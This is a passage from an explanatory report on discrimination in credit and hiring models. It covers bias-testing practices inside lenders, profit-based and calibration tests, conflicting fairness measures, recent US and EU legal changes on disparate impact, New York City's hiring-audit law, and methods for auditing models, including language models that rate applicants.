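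Many lenders also bar the people who build a model from seeing the results of its bias tests. Modellers work in what banks call the first line, and the staff who test for discrimination work in the second. Only the second line has data on applicants' race or sex, because lenders fear that a modeller with access to that data might commit disparate treatment. An engineer explained that modellers were told to change the model but not what was wrong with it, so they had to guess at a fix and send it back for another test.

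One institution lets its modellers use an automatic estimator that reports a model's bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits the number of attempts, because a modeller who tried 150 versions could infer a good deal about the hidden race data from how the results changed. Other lenders have started to let a first-line team test for disparities after it has built its best model. One engineer cited the separation between model building and bias testing as part of the reason for leaving a company.

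The separation also affects documentation. The modellers' file describes the inputs and methods, while the fair lending team's file records the gaps between groups. An examiner who reads only the modellers' file may find a careful account of the model but no sign that it failed a bias test.

Business managers may overrule the fair lending team even when it finds a better model. Participants described the team as an adviser. An executive may decide that an alternative costs too much, keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Managers usually decide case by case how much accuracy they will give up, and some refuse to give up any. One participant knew modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in AUC.

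Two participants pointed out that the same lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. A tolerance of 2.5% would let the hypothetical lender's AUC fall from 0.780 to about 0.760. A lender with that policy can hardly claim that an alternative with an AUC of 0.776 is too inaccurate to use. If the lender's files record both the tolerance and the rejection of the alternative, an examiner can compare them and find the inconsistency more easily than by studying outcomes.

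But lenders also write documentation to defend themselves. If a model shows a disparity and the lender still wants to use it, staff often prepare a memo for the regulator that lists the model's inputs, performance and tests, and explains why the lender rejected any alternatives. Black and colleagues call such work "defensive documentation" when it replaces an earnest search for a better model. One lawyer's firm often ran no statistical tests on models with ordinary credit inputs, partly because it was unsure what it would change in response to the results.

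The sample was not representative. It included no one from smaller institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their work as better than it was. The study therefore cannot show what share of American lenders use any particular method. The accounts of weak searches and overruled advice are probably its most reliable findings, since participants had little reason to invent them.

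The interviews also took place before much of the recent change in federal policy. Legal 500 reports that the CFPB has stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. If lenders ran these programmes mainly because of examinations, they may now do less testing and keep less documentation. Some states are partly making up for the federal change. Attorneys general from 14 states have reaffirmed that disparate impact protections are enforceable and have recommended scrutiny of machine-learning tools. From January 2027, California must generally examine certain state-chartered banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least once every four years, but only for discrimination in mortgage lending.

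### Reasons as a record of one decision

A refusal letter is also part of the documentation, and the applicant may be the only person outside the lender who sees it. The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that American lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex model, and that a reason from a sample form is not enough if it does not reflect the real one. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation under it, so it would remain if the agency withdrew both circulars.

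An examiner can learn more by comparing refusal letters than by reading them individually. The regulation generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Suppose "length of residence" appears as a reason in 30% of the 1,160 refusals in group B and 12% of the 3,200 in group A. No single letter looks suspicious, but the examiner can see from the pattern which input to investigate first. The comparison helps only if the stated reasons are accurate, which some car lenders had never checked.

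European applicants can ask for a fuller explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then would not explain it adequately. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

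Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not use it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell an applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the woman whose 8.7% risk was too high for a lender with a 5% cut-off could be told that she would have got the loan without the late payment. She could also be told that using 30% of her credit limit instead of 70% would have put her risk just under 5%, low enough to get the loan. An American notice would not have to include either fact.

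A company may claim that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The Court ruled that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which settles the question by weighing the interests on both sides. An official can therefore examine records that the applicant may never see.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran online experiments to test whether different explanations of credit decisions helped consumers notice mistakes. The effect depended on the kind of error, and more information did not always help, so a longer letter explaining a decision may not protect applicants better.

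The type of error plausibly matters because people know their own circumstances better than they know the model. If a letter states that the applicant uses 70% of her credit limit and she knows the figure is 14%, she can challenge it. If the model gives too much weight to card use for everyone in group B, the letter may be correct in every detail, and she would need other people's results to see the problem.

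### Harms that nobody measured

A file can reveal a missing test, an unreported change or a warning that managers ignored. It cannot reveal the size of a harm that nobody measured, and a thorough file may even give false comfort. Lenders often monitor their applicants with the population stability index, which compares the shares of applicants in each score band now with the shares when they built the model:

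PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little has changed and one above 0.25 calls for action. Suppose that 30% of each group originally had low scores, 40% had middle scores and 30% had high scores. Group A, with 80% of applicants, stays the same, while group B's scores fall:

| | Low | Middle | High | PSI |
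|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, originally | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| Group B, now | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 |
| All applicants, now | 36% | 38% | 26% | 0.02 |

The lender's monthly report shows 0.02, well within the safe range, and a validator signs it. The file omits Group B's figure of 0.46 because nobody calculated it. The fall may reflect a real change in risk or a fault in the data, but the lender has no reason to find out. An examiner would discover the shift at once if she asked for the figure by group and the lender had data on group membership.

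Official guidance does not necessarily prompt a bank to examine how its model treats different groups. FinRegLab left detailed discussion of fair lending out of its 2026 guide to managing credit models because federal regulators were changing the requirements. A bank could follow the guide closely and still document nothing about how its model treats those groups.

Supporters of documentation reply that regulators should require particular tests. If every file had to contain calibration, approval rates and score changes for each group, a blank would itself show that something was wrong. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* gave some evidence that clear expectations change practice. Many lenders adopted BISG as their standard way to estimate race after the CFPB published a paper on it. Several participants also wanted the agency to set a number for how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

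A testing requirement would also weaken one reason lenders have for not testing. One lawyer explained that testing without a legal mandate can increase a firm's legal risk, presumably because a bad result becomes evidence against it. A cautious lender may therefore prefer not to know, but it could not avoid the evidence by skipping a mandatory test.

Choosing tests that stay useful is difficult. Black and colleagues observe that a fixed list of methods might have discouraged the lenders that tried newer, more effective ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by prescribing which results lenders must report, such as default rates by group, and letting them choose how to search for a better model. Lenders would still tend to test only for the required traits, as they already do with race and sex. A model that treated older applicants badly could therefore pass every required test if none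 measured age.

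## The dispute over what counts as a violation

A regulator that requires lenders to run particular tests must first decide which results count as violations. People disagree about this even when they have the same records. For example, three common definitions of a violation lead to three different verdicts on the loans that Coots and colleagues audited.

### One set of loans

All 79,251 were three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. A model approved and priced them without human intervention, and it received neither race nor sex. The platform inferred race with BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. The averages were:

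| Borrowers | Interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

If a violation means using a protected trait, there is none here. A comparison of average prices shows that Black borrowers paid 0.8 points more than White borrowers, while women paid about the same as men. Comparing prices with risk leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that Black borrowers got relatively cheap loans and women paid too much.

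### The profit-based test

The comparison of prices with risk rests on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much.

Take one-year loans on which borrowers either repay in full with interest or pay nothing. If a share d of borrowers default and the interest rate is r, the lender's return is

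(1 − d) × (1 + r) − 1

To earn 8% from people with a 10% risk of default, the lender must charge 20%. Suppose its model puts women's risk at 11% when it is really 10%. The lender charges them 21.3% and earns 9.2%. If the model puts another group's risk at 10% when it is really 11%, the lender charges them 20% and earns 6.8%.

Borrowers repay real loans in instalments, and some repay early. Coots and colleagues therefore calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate i that satisfies

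amount lent = Σ payment in month t / (1 + i)^(t/12)

They did this for each group's loans combined. The gap between women and men was 0.8 points. For scale, an extra 0.8 points of interest on the average woman's loan of $9,418 would cost her about $4 a month.

The test requires only the payments and an estimate of each borrower's group, so an examiner can run it without seeing the model's inputs. It is also more reliable than comparing default rates when groups differ in risk, provided the lender wants the same return from everyone. This lender instead aimed for higher returns on riskier loans to compensate for the risk, so the lower returns from Black borrowers and men would have had an innocent explanation if they had been unusually safe customers. But they were among the groups with the highest target returns, and the lender lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Under its own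 pricing policy, their loans should have earned slightly more than others.

Another innocent explanation is that some borrowers are better at turning down poor offers. In the platform's later data, only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted an offer. If men and Black applicants shopped around more, the loans they accepted would be less profitable even if the model had priced everyone correctly. Coots and colleagues estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found similar gaps. The estimate is least reliable for people who declined, because the formula behind it was fitted to people who accepted.

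The test can miss serious discrimination in approvals. A lender could refuse half of Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly and still pass. Realised returns also reflect events that no model could have foreseen. Borrowers were repaying these loans during the pandemic, when job losses and government relief may have affected groups differently. The same test on loans from other years would show whether the gaps persist.

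### A blind model that overcharged women

Coots and colleagues traced the gaps to calibration errors in their reconstruction of the platform's model. The reconstruction substantially underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. It was well calibrated for men and for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

The platform could object that the errors come from the researchers' model, not its own. The researchers respond by examining the interest rates the platform actually charged. Rates should rise with the lender's own estimate of risk, so people who pay the same rate should default about equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. This evidence is stronger than the errors because it does not depend on the researchers' model. A regulator could repeat the test at other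 lenders, which normally have records of both rates and defaults.

Leaving out sex may have helped cause the error for women. A model without that information has to give a man and a woman with identical files the same estimated risk of default, which will be too high for the woman if women with such files default less often than men. Nobody knows why the difference exists. Coots and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short. They also point out that poor calibration does not necessarily mean the developers were negligent.

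The researchers then added sex and the estimated probabilities of race to the model. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.665 to 0.667, but the model became well calibrated for every group they tested. They estimated how approvals and prices would change if the platform used it:

| Applicants | Change in approval rate (points) | Change in average interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
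| White, Hispanic and Asian | +1 | About 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | About 0 |

American law forbids this repair, because pricing credit by race or sex is disparate treatment. Fewer Black applicants would get loans, and those who did would pay more, so the repair would also look like a new harm to anyone who judges lenders by approval rates. Even women's average interest rate would not fall, perhaps because the newly approved women would be riskier than those approved before.

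The lender might find a lawful input that explains the differences in risk, but it is unclear what that input would be. The lender could also build many blind models and use data on sex only to choose the best-calibrated one. That would raise the same legal question as any search that uses race or sex to select a model.

The researchers inferred race using BISG, which makes errors and relies partly on addresses, so some of the improvement they got from adding race may have come from knowing where people live. Although they describe Black borrowers as benefiting from low prices, approval is a doubtful benefit for someone who then defaults and damages her credit record.

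### Why the measures conflict

Lenders generally cannot avoid the dispute by satisfying every measure of fairness at once. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default. A score sorts them into a low-risk band, where 5% would default, and a high-risk band, where 30% would. These default rates hold for both groups, so the score is calibrated. But the low-risk band contains 800 people from group A and only 400 from group B.

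The table compares three ways of making decisions, with group A's figure first in each cell:

| | Approved | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only the low-risk band | 80% / 40% | 16% / 53% | 40% / 10% | 5% / 5% |
| Equal approval rates | 80% / 80% | 16% / 18% | 40% / 70% | 5% / 17.5% |
| Equal error rates | 76% / 72% | 20% / 20% | 40% / 40% | 5.3% / 11.1% |

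If the lender approves only the low-risk band, it treats people of equal risk alike. But among people who would have repaid, those in group B are more than three times as likely to be refused as those in group A. To equalise approval rates, the lender would have to approve 400 people from group B's high-risk band while refusing everyone in group A's, and so treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

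The bottom row supposes a different model, one that approves 80% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters in both groups. Its approvals carry twice as much risk in group B as in group A. To see why, let d be the share of a group that would default, g the share of its good borrowers whom the lender approves, and b the share of its defaulters whom the lender approves. The odds of default among approved people are

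[d / (1 − d)] × (b / g)

If error rates are equal, b and g are the same in both groups, so the odds must differ whenever d does, unless the lender approves no defaulters. A perfect model would approve no defaulters, and would have equal error rates and perfect calibration. But its approval rates would still differ, at 90% for group A and 80% for group B.

More accurate predictions can therefore reduce the conflict over errors but not the conflict over approvals. A court or legislature that calls one of these gaps a violation also chooses which of the others to tolerate.

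### What federal agencies now prohibit

American federal agencies now use intent as the test for a violation in consumer credit. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. Under the rule, the Act does not include the "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. Using a neutral criterion is still illegal if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected trait.

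That wording leaves out most proxies that arise during model fitting, because nobody designed them. The case is harder when a lender later discovers such a proxy and keeps it because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about government hiring, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, keeping the proxy for profit would probably be lawful, although a claimant could use the lender's knowledge as evidence of discriminatory purpose.

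The new official commentary also comes close to the view that a model complies if its inputs are neutral. It describes credit scoring systems as generally treating applicants "objectively" and so avoiding problems of disparate treatment. The CFPB deleted the previous version's warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could still be challenged for their effects. The audited platform treated everyone objectively in this sense but still charged women more than their risk justified.

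The CFPB's main argument concerns the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's state of mind, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The main federal law on job discrimination refers to consequences when it mentions practices that "adversely affect" an employee's status. The CFPB finds no similar language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

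The CFPB accepts that history supports the opponents. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices, and the regulation had recognised the effects test since 1977. The CFPB gives more weight to the Act's text, but some opponents reply that the text does refer to effects, or that the Supreme Court never required particular words. The Court has not decided the question for this Act. *Loper Bright* (2024) requires judges to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency, so neither the new rule nor the decades of contrary regulation will bind them.

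The CFPB also fears that lenders who are liable for disparate impact will consider protected traits to limit their own risk, and will avoid new methods whose effects they cannot predict. Many commenters on the rule answered that disparate impact matters more as complex models spread. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, but the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and has authority over some lenders, went further on 7 August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims of any kind. It will still bring cases of intentional discrimination, including those in which a neutral policy conceals the intent. The statement cites a 12 June opinion in which the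 Justice Department interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as the CFPB does.

Much of the FTC's case is that almost any policy affects groups differently, so agencies can accuse whomever they like, and firms can protect themselves only by balancing their results by race. This is a strong objection to treating every gap in approval rates as a violation, but a weaker one to the profit-based test, which allows any difference in price that reflects risk. However, the most direct repair for the audited model would have used race and sex, and the FTC condemns decisions made that way. The FTC also criticises BISG for high error rates among minorities, but nobody could have run the audit without an estimate of that kind.

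The FTC also notes an unresolved dispute over whether White people and men can bring disparate impact claims. On the audited loans, White borrowers paid more relative to their risk than Black borrowers did. If courts barred such claims by White people and men, women might have a case against the platform, while White men who paid more than Black men of equal risk would not.

The change in definition has already affected a case. According to the FTC, its lawyers dropped a credit discrimination charge against Asbury Automotive, a car dealership group, because they lacked evidence of intent and could have proceeded only on disparate impact.

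Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, filed the first in Washington on 27 May with three other organisations, including SolasAI, which sells software for testing models for discrimination. They argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and judges. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October.

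A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people who are refused credit in the meantime. The Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

### Where effects still count

Mortgages fall under a second federal statute, the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* covers disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* describes the housing department and the Justice Department as also rejecting or stepping back from the theory. Private claimants can still sue, because a change in agency priorities does not overturn the Court's ruling. They must identify a policy that causes the disparity and a less discriminatory alternative. A bank that used the same scoring model for mortgages and personal loans could therefore break federal law when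 using it for mortgages but not for personal loans.

State laws, such as the one in Illinois, add differences. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, and predicts that the mix of rules will make compliance hazardous for banks. Some state laws apply to lending, some to hiring and some to both, so a lender has to check each one. The FTC acknowledges that its policy does not override state laws. A lender that operates nationally may find it simplest to use one model that satisfies the strictest state.

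Outside statutes like these, the idea that only creditworthiness can justify a gap in prices has fairly little support. Coots and colleagues cite three cases, none of which concerned an algorithm: two trial court decisions, from 1997 and 2008, and a 1998 appeals court decision.

Under European law, a practice can be discriminatory without intent. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 says indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The directive covers services offered to the public, and a directive of 2004 applies a similar definition to sex. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the provider must prove that there was none. Countries may let claimants establish those facts with statistics, but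 neither directive sets a threshold like the four-fifths rule.

A European court examining loans like these might accept accurate pricing as a legitimate aim. The lender would then struggle to show that a model that overestimates women's risk is an appropriate way to achieve it. The lender's best defence would be that no lawful model does better. The court would need evidence about alternative models to judge that defence, much as an American court would in a disparate impact case.

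European law also restricts the statistical repair. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to ignore sex when pricing new policies, even where it predicts claims. Young women, who tend to have fewer serious accidents than young men, can therefore pay more than their risk justifies, which European law accepted in this case in order to treat individual men and women alike.

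### Charging people what they will bear

Some pricing seems unfair although it may not discriminate against any protected group. Suppose two borrowers take out one-year loans and each has a 10% risk of default. A lender charges one of them 20% interest and the other 24%, because its model predicts that the second borrower won't compare offers. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, the lender expects to earn 8% on the first loan and 11.6% on the second.

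Whether this is also discrimination depends on who fails to shop around. If 60% of women and 40% of men pay the higher rate, the lender earns 10.2% from women and 9.4% from men. The profit-based test would detect that gap, which is almost as large as the one in the audit. An examiner would also have to check calibration to learn whether the lender was pricing by willingness to pay or had misestimated risk. Coots and colleagues argue that the test should flag the gap in both cases, because American courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse for such gaps.

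If half of each sex pays the higher rate, the lender earns 9.8% from both and passes the test, even though half of its customers pay four percentage points more because they didn't compare offers. An examiner could find this by comparing returns between people who shop around and people who don't, but she would have to think of checking, and she might have no rule to enforce.

British insurers similarly used to attract new customers with low prices and then raise the price at each renewal, so loyal customers paid more. This practice is known as price walking. The Financial Conduct Authority estimated that six million home and motor policyholders were paying high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their risk. The practice was generally lawful, and how long a customer has been with an insurer is not a protected trait.

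Since January 2022, the regulator has banned insurers from quoting renewing home or motor customers more than they would charge an equivalent new customer who bought through the same channel. The ban turned a disputed principle into a rule that is easy to test, because a reviewer can calculate the price for a new customer with the same details and compare it with the renewal quote. Insurers may still vary prices for other reasons, and the rule does not apply to loans.

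Defenders of the old prices could argue that discounts reward customers for making an effort and keep insurers competing. Customers who switched every year did benefit, and some of them lost cheap introductory deals because of the ban. But many loyal customers did not know they were paying extra and might reasonably have expected to pay less. The ban favoured loyal customers at some expense to those who switched, which is a choice about fairness as well as competition.

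### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The platform could settle whether its model is miscalibrated by releasing its risk scores, and the comparison would be more reliable if it used borrowers who stated their race and sex instead of estimates from names. Researchers could test whether a lawful fix exists by collecting information on savings or family support and seeing whether it removes the gap. If it did, the lender would have a much weaker excuse for keeping the old model.

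The argument about how liability affects lenders can also be partly tested. Since July 2026, personal lenders in some states have faced liability for the effects of their decisions, and those in other states only the federal rule. If the CFPB is right, lenders under only the federal rule should adopt new methods faster and pay less attention to race. If its opponents are right, price gaps that risk cannot explain should grow among those lenders. The comparison will be difficult because many lenders use the same model in every state and few outside the mortgage market record race. The federal agencies that could collect the data have just abandoned liability for effects, the theory under which they would use it.

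Only a court or Congress can settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers discriminatory effects. That decision would determine what lenders must do, but people could still reasonably think the legal definition was wrong.

Data can show how much equal approval rates would cost compared with equal treatment of equal risks, but not whether that cost is justified. In the example with two risk bands, equal approval rates mean 400 more loans to group B. Of these borrowers, 280 would repay and 120 would default. At the earlier figures of $600 earned on a repaid loan and $5,400 lost on a default, the lender would lose $480,000, or about $1,700 for each additional borrower who would repay. Whether the lender should bear that cost, pass it on to other borrowers, leave it to the taxpayer or refuse the 280 is a question of values.

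## What outside auditors can establish

Facts about a scoring model can settle a dispute only if someone outside the firm can get hold of them. Regulators, researchers, journalists and hired auditors have very different access to a firm's models. The table gives one violation, or sign of a violation, that an auditor could show with each kind of access, and one that she would miss:

| What the auditor has | Could show | Would miss |
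|---|---|---|
| Figures the firm publishes | A selection rate for one group far below another's | Different treatment of two identical applicants |
| Matched test applications | Different treatment of two identical applicants because of a name | A postcode rule, if both applications give the same address |
| Decisions on many files | A gap in approval rates caused by the postcode rule | A postcode penalty too small to change a decision |
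| Scores on many files | The small postcode penalty | Risk estimates that are too high for women |
| Full records and the model | The overestimates for women, by comparison with repayments | A branch manager who talks people in group B out of applying |

A gap in selection or approval rates is evidence of disparate impact, not proof, because the firm may be able to justify it. Auditors with full records may still need other kinds of access. For example, two testers visiting a branch might expose a manager whose conduct leaves no trace in the lender's files.

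### New York's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has to compute each group's selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group scoring above the median if it scores them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an adverse impact ratio. The law requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

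The ratio of two groups' pass rates can differ widely between the median score and the employer's real cut-off. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores averaging 700 and 690, with a standard deviation of 50, the lower-scoring group's pass rate is 0.85 times the other's at the median. That ratio falls to 0.68 if the employer interviews only people who score above 770.

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them reported at least one ratio below 0.80. Compulsory publication therefore reveals some possible problems. But the law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, and a reader often cannot tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it. If an employer has too little data, its auditor may use test data instead. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce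 the applicants' scores. Random scores will show almost no gap between groups, however the tool scores real applicants.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 400 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to group B, while the most successful group has a selection rate of 45%. The published ratio of the two rates is 0.89. If another 500 applicants did not state their race, group B's true selection rate could be as low as 400/1,500 or as high as 900/1,500, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.80. The method assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, which is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

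### What an employer's silence proves

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 373 may have been complying with the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose one employer gives a program's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each. A second uses the same program but gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. The first needs an audit and the second may not, but an applicant could not tell which employer was which.

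Wright and colleagues found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, but the number of those in breach could be anything from zero to 253. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Others may have had no automated tool, sent their notices by email, or put the audit where nobody found it. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a problem the researchers call "null compliance."

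The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer has a reason to withhold a low ratio. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, whereas posting the ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

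Enforcement did little to change these incentives. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place, a serious fault because the system relied on complaints.

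The department accepted most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a firm that conducts these audits. By November 2026 the department had more staff and a new research division, and the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. Closer checking should catch incomplete or outdated audits. To find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, inspectors would have to learn how much weight each employer gives the score, which websites don't show.

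### Matched applications

An auditor can test a firm without relying on the firm's own figures by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of race or sex, usually the name. Researchers have long tested employers this way with invented résumés. Suppose an auditor sends an employer 200 pairs, and in 26 of them only one of the two applicants gets an interview. If names made no difference, each group should get about half of those 26 interviews. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so it would be strong evidence of disparate treatment, even if the auditor knew nothing about how the employer decides.

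Matched testing with invented applicants works better for insurance quotes and job applications than for loans, because a lender fetches the applicant's file from a credit bureau and an invented person has no file. Most scoring models also never receive a name, so changing the name cannot detect proxies among the other inputs. A matched test of a lender is more useful for checking the staff who handle applications than for checking the model.

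Language models, which some firms now use to assess applications, do take names as input. Studies disagree about whether these models favour or penalise minority applicants. Research on charitable aid suggested that the test format might explain the disagreement. The same models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

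Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage but did not find it. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and rewording the instructions had no measurable effect. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. The results rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one in the aid study, but not in lending or triage.

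The format determined what the test could reveal. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they placed all four equal every time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so an auditor can't infer anything about race from the ties. An auditor who used only this format would report perfect equality without learning how the model chooses between applicants who differ. To get an informative ranking, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and balance the names across them.

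Being listed first also raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect measured for race or sex, although the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In their test of reworded instructions, Black applicants at first seemed to lose about 0.3 points on the five-point scale because a scheduling error had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

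Little of this applies to a conventional scoring model. A scorecard or boosted-tree model receives a fixed set of inputs and scores each applicant separately, so there are no instructions to reword and the order of applicants has no effect. It gives the same file the same score every time. But an auditor who tests such a model with invented files can still make the scheduling error if the files for one group are weaker than those for the other. And a lender that uses a language model to summarise applications before scoring them introduces the problems of format into an otherwise conventional process.

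### From decisions to scores

Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to five percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and an auditor can submit files to the model and see its decisions. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied how many files the auditor would need if she could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

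After each decision, the auditor finds which pair of approval rates more than five points apart best fits the results so far, and which pair with a smaller gap fits best. If the first pair fits at least 16 times better, she reports a violation. If the second fits about five times better, she reports compliance. Otherwise she submits another file, up to a limit of 4,000.

The researchers tried this on neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. They also gave the auditor the model's scores or its log-odds (the z of the credit formula) instead of its decisions. The table shows the average number of files over 20 runs for one model on each of two data sets:

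| Data | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Older US census data ("Adult") | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Scores halved the work on the older data but barely helped on the California data. Log-odds contain no more information than scores, since an auditor who knows that an applicant's chance of default is 8.7% can calculate that z is −2.35. The large saving from log-odds must therefore come from measuring the gap on a different scale with a different tolerance, not from better access. Audits that use scores or log-odds also compare the groups' averages, which can differ even when approval rates do not. An auditor could use either to decide quickly whether to look further, but would still need the decisions to prove a gap in approvals.

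The size of the gap mattered more than the kind of access. With access only to decisions, the auditor always found the 17-point gap, but she reached no conclusion in a quarter of the runs on the California data. A rough calculation with the same stopping rule suggests that she would need about 500 files to report a violation by the lender that approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. If group B's approval rate were 53%, two points beyond the tolerance, she would need about 21,000 files, twice as many as the lender receives in a year.

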